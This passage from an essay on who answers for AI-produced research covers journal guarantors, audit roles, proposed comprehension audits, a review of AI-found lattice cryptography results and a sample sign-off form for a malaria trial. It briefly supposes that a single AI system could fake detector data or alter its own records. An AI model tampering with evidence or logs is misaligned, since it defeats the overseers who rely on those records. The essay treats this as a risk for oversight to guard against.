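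Fraud led medical journals to reconsider who should answer for a whole paper. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* recounts how colleagues of two researchers, John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, accepted credit as co-authors for work they had not done. When people questioned the papers, some of these co-authors disowned them. *When Authorship Fails* (Rennie, Yank and Emanuel, 1997) proposed replacing the list of authors with a list of contributors that states what each person did. One or more contributors would also be guarantors, who would make an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project and answer for all of it. The editor of the BMJ announced in *Authorship is dying* (Smith, 1997) that his journal would publish such lists.

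| Who answers for the whole | What they must do themselves | What they may take from others |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-maker | Consider every discipline's view, decide, and explain the decision in writing | Each discipline's review of its own evidence |
| Lead auditor | Follow the work closely enough to judge the main decisions, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient | Most of the checking, within limits that the lead auditor sets |
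| Guarantor | Oversee and double-check the project as a whole | The detailed work on each part, from a named contributor |

A guarantor can do this job for a paper by five doctors, but it is too much for anyone signing for an AI plan that no single person can check. The best fit for the malaria plan is the lead auditor's role, combined with the FDA's written memo and protection for dissenters. But these rules only work if people follow them. In January 2026, ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, quoted a trainer who had the impression that guidance on the new auditing standard was slow to reach front-line staff.

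### When the author is a model

A CMS review committee can question people who understand an analysis, so it does not have to reproduce the analysis itself. Weber's team had already published one search that was not sensitive enough, then spent nine months improving its method. When the committee asked about a weak point, the team knew what it had tried there and why those attempts had failed. A language model that has finished its work may have only its logs to answer from, and a new copy that reads them knows the work second-hand, much as the committee does.

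The committee also learns less from a model's answers. A physicist who spends three days on a new cross-check before replying has tested the claim again, but a model can reply within minutes without testing anything. As with boundary claims, the committee should accept only evidence it can inspect, not an explanation.

LIGO's argument against tampering would be weaker too. The Detection Committee pointed out that no known person, or even small group likely to collude, had all the skills needed to replace the data with a convincing fake, but one AI system might have them all. If an AI system had written the detector software and run the analysis, the committee would have needed records that the system could not alter.

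### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Even when a model writes everything, some person asked for the work and accepted it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, in a meeting similar to the oral defence of a thesis. The audits are designed for companies that use AI to develop more AI, but an organiser could use them for other work.

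The auditors choose a *contribution*, such as an experiment, a new data set or a change to how the company trains its models. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors pick some contributions at random, and others because they are important or show signs that nobody read the work carefully. They prepare without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. In the meeting, people can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

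Random selection is meant to reveal a general loss of understanding. If people no longer understand a quarter of the contributions, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these. If they no longer understand one in twenty, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and the process that led to the result, but needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field can't yet explain that. Different people can answer different questions, but each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it.

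If the team fails, the company must pause the release of everything that depends on the contribution until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

One of their fictional examples shows why the questions need follow-ups. A team leader explains well how a program ranks the results of training runs and promotes the best one. When asked what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the review.

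In the other example, an engineer reruns a test that gave an odd result, drops the first run and can't justify doing so. The team still passes the comprehension audit, because the engineer understands the gap in the reasoning. So passing doesn't show that the work is correct. The audit can supplement the other checks on the malaria plan but can't replace any of them.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations to show that people's attention is declining. Compared with early 2024, before coding agents were common, reviewers in June 2026 left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with detectable AI use and 46% as many on other changes. The share of these other changes that any person reviewed stayed at about 80%. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%, or to around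 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

These figures are only indirect evidence about understanding. Comments declined almost as much for changes with no detectable AI use, which could mean that much AI use goes undetected, or that automatic tools now catch the small faults people used to comment on. Companies may also review their private code differently.

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, each taking roughly 45 hours of auditors' time and seven hours of staff time, for totals of about 1,000 and 150 hours. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be reluctant to fail it, and want the law to eventually require external auditors. They also discuss the danger that a company will scapegoat a person for a system that person could not control. In response, they argue that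 the whole team shares responsibility, and only for what it could reasonably understand.

The proposal is hardest to apply to output that exceeds the best expert's ability. If nobody can explain a proof, the team would fail even if the proof were correct. For results with a machine-checked proof, it would make sense to examine people only on the formal statement and its definitions.

### Two weeks with the lattice results

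The Cryptography Incident Review Group took two weeks in November 2026 to assess Anthropic's lattice papers. The papers came with machine-checked proofs, so the urgent question was how the results would affect people who use encryption.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group judged that the new attack needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than previously known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because breaking the older systems takes far fewer quantum resources. It also told them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace a broken method quickly. To give this advice, the group had to go beyond the proofs and weigh the new attack against the risks of delay.

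AI models helped the group estimate how many operations the attack would take. If the models had missed a better version of the attack, the standards would have looked safer than they are. But the estimate was far more than 2^1000 operations, so the conclusion would be the same even if the models had overestimated by a factor of a billion billion. An organiser can rely more on an AI estimate when only an enormous error would change the decision.

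A day later, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found no practical attack and saw more danger in rushing to change keys. His assessment is only partly independent, because he cites Anthropic's own statement that the attacks are impractical against the standards. He added that experts should reassess the strength of keys under the standards, and that sorting everything out would take weeks or months.

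The group expected better versions of the attack soon, but left open whether they would make real systems easier to break. It could not have settled that in two weeks, or perhaps in two years. According to Anthropic, a proposed signature system called HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review before the company's Mythos model improved the best attack on it in 60 hours, in effect halving the strength of its keys. A sign-off on something that people can attack should therefore have an expiry date.

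The assessment also covered only what Anthropic had submitted, so the group's statement was not a general assurance about encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government, and they said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

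It is also unclear who is accountable for the statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that the members serve in a personal capacity and that the group's website gives no indication of whether it has formal authority. This arrangement may be enough for advice that others are free to ignore, but someone who authorises a drug trial has to give their name.

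### A sign-off form for the malaria plan

Suppose two specialists have separately checked 110 of the malaria plan's 120 critical claims, and nobody could judge the other ten. With the same error and detection rates as before, and a correlation of 0.5 between the specialists' misses, the chance that all 120 claims are true is about 31%, which is too low for anyone to sign for giving the drug to children.

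But the next decision may be much smaller. A first trial in 40 healthy adults does not depend on the price, the packaging or the dose for a child. Suppose it depends on only 30 of the critical claims, and none of the ten unjudged ones is among them. The chance that all 30 are true is then 0.994^30, or about 83%. Doctors will also be watching the volunteers and can stop the trial, which they could not do once the drug was on sale in several countries. The signatory still has to decide whether 83% is enough, and may ask for a third check of the toxicology first. If they go ahead, the completed form might look like this:

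| Entry | What the signatory records |
|---|---|
| Decision | One supervised trial in 40 healthy adults. This signature does not cover children, sale or price. |
| Version | Version 7 of the plan, with the AI system's logs, in an archive that neither the system nor the reviewers can edit |
| Claims checked | 30 critical claims, eight of them boundary claims, each with a named owner and a second reviewer |
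| Claims not checked | Ten claims elsewhere in the plan, listed by name. The trial does not depend on them. |
| Machine checks | A proof checker accepted the dose calculation. The toxicologist confirmed that the formal statement uses the right tablet and dose. |
| Blind checks | The chemist worked on altered purity readings. The toxicologist set a limit for the by-product before seeing the plan's figure. |
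| Detection rate | Reviewers found 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80% (95% interval: 56–94%). |
| Chance that all 30 claims are true | About 83%, if the assumptions about error rates and shared misses hold |
| Understanding | Owners explained 17 randomly chosen claims from the raw evidence, without AI help. |
| Open objections | The second toxicologist wants a lower starting dose. The objection and the signatory's written reply are attached. |
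| Verified by the signatory | The wording of the decision, the status of every claim, the joint verdict on every boundary claim, and the reply to every objection |
| Taken on trust | The specialists' judgement within their own fields, the laboratory's honesty, and the reviewers' word that they did not look at hidden answers |
| Expiry | Six months from today, or earlier if the purity figure changes, a new by-product appears or a reviewer withdraws a verdict |
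| Signature | Name, position and date, beside the signatures of the specialists for their own claims |
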